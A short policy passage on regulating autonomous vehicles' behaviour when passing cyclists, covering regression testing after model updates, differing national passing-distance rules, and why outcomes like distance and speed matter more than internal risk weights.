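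The safety report that Britain's advisers proposed would probably cover a deliberate change to a tradeoff rule, but a company might change one without knowing it. If a new prediction model underestimated the cyclist's risk, the whole fleet could pass close even though no one had changed the weight in the rule. Regulators should require companies to rerun the same passing scenarios after every update and report any change in distance or speed, whatever the update was meant to alter.

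### Crossing a border

Different places may reach different decisions, and under the UN agreement a vehicle approved in one country can be sold in others. Suppose one country's public wants a passing distance of 1.5 metres and its neighbour's wants 2. If the limit is separate from the driving model, the AV can look it up by location, as it does a speed limit. A network that learned its passing distance from examples would need the local rule as an input, or the company would need a separate version for each country. Either way, someone would have to test the network under both rules.

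Two companies can both give cyclists a weight of 1.5, and their vehicles can still drive differently if the companies estimate risk differently. Countries that want every manufacturer to treat cyclists the same way would do better to agree on how much room a vehicle leaves and how fast it passes.
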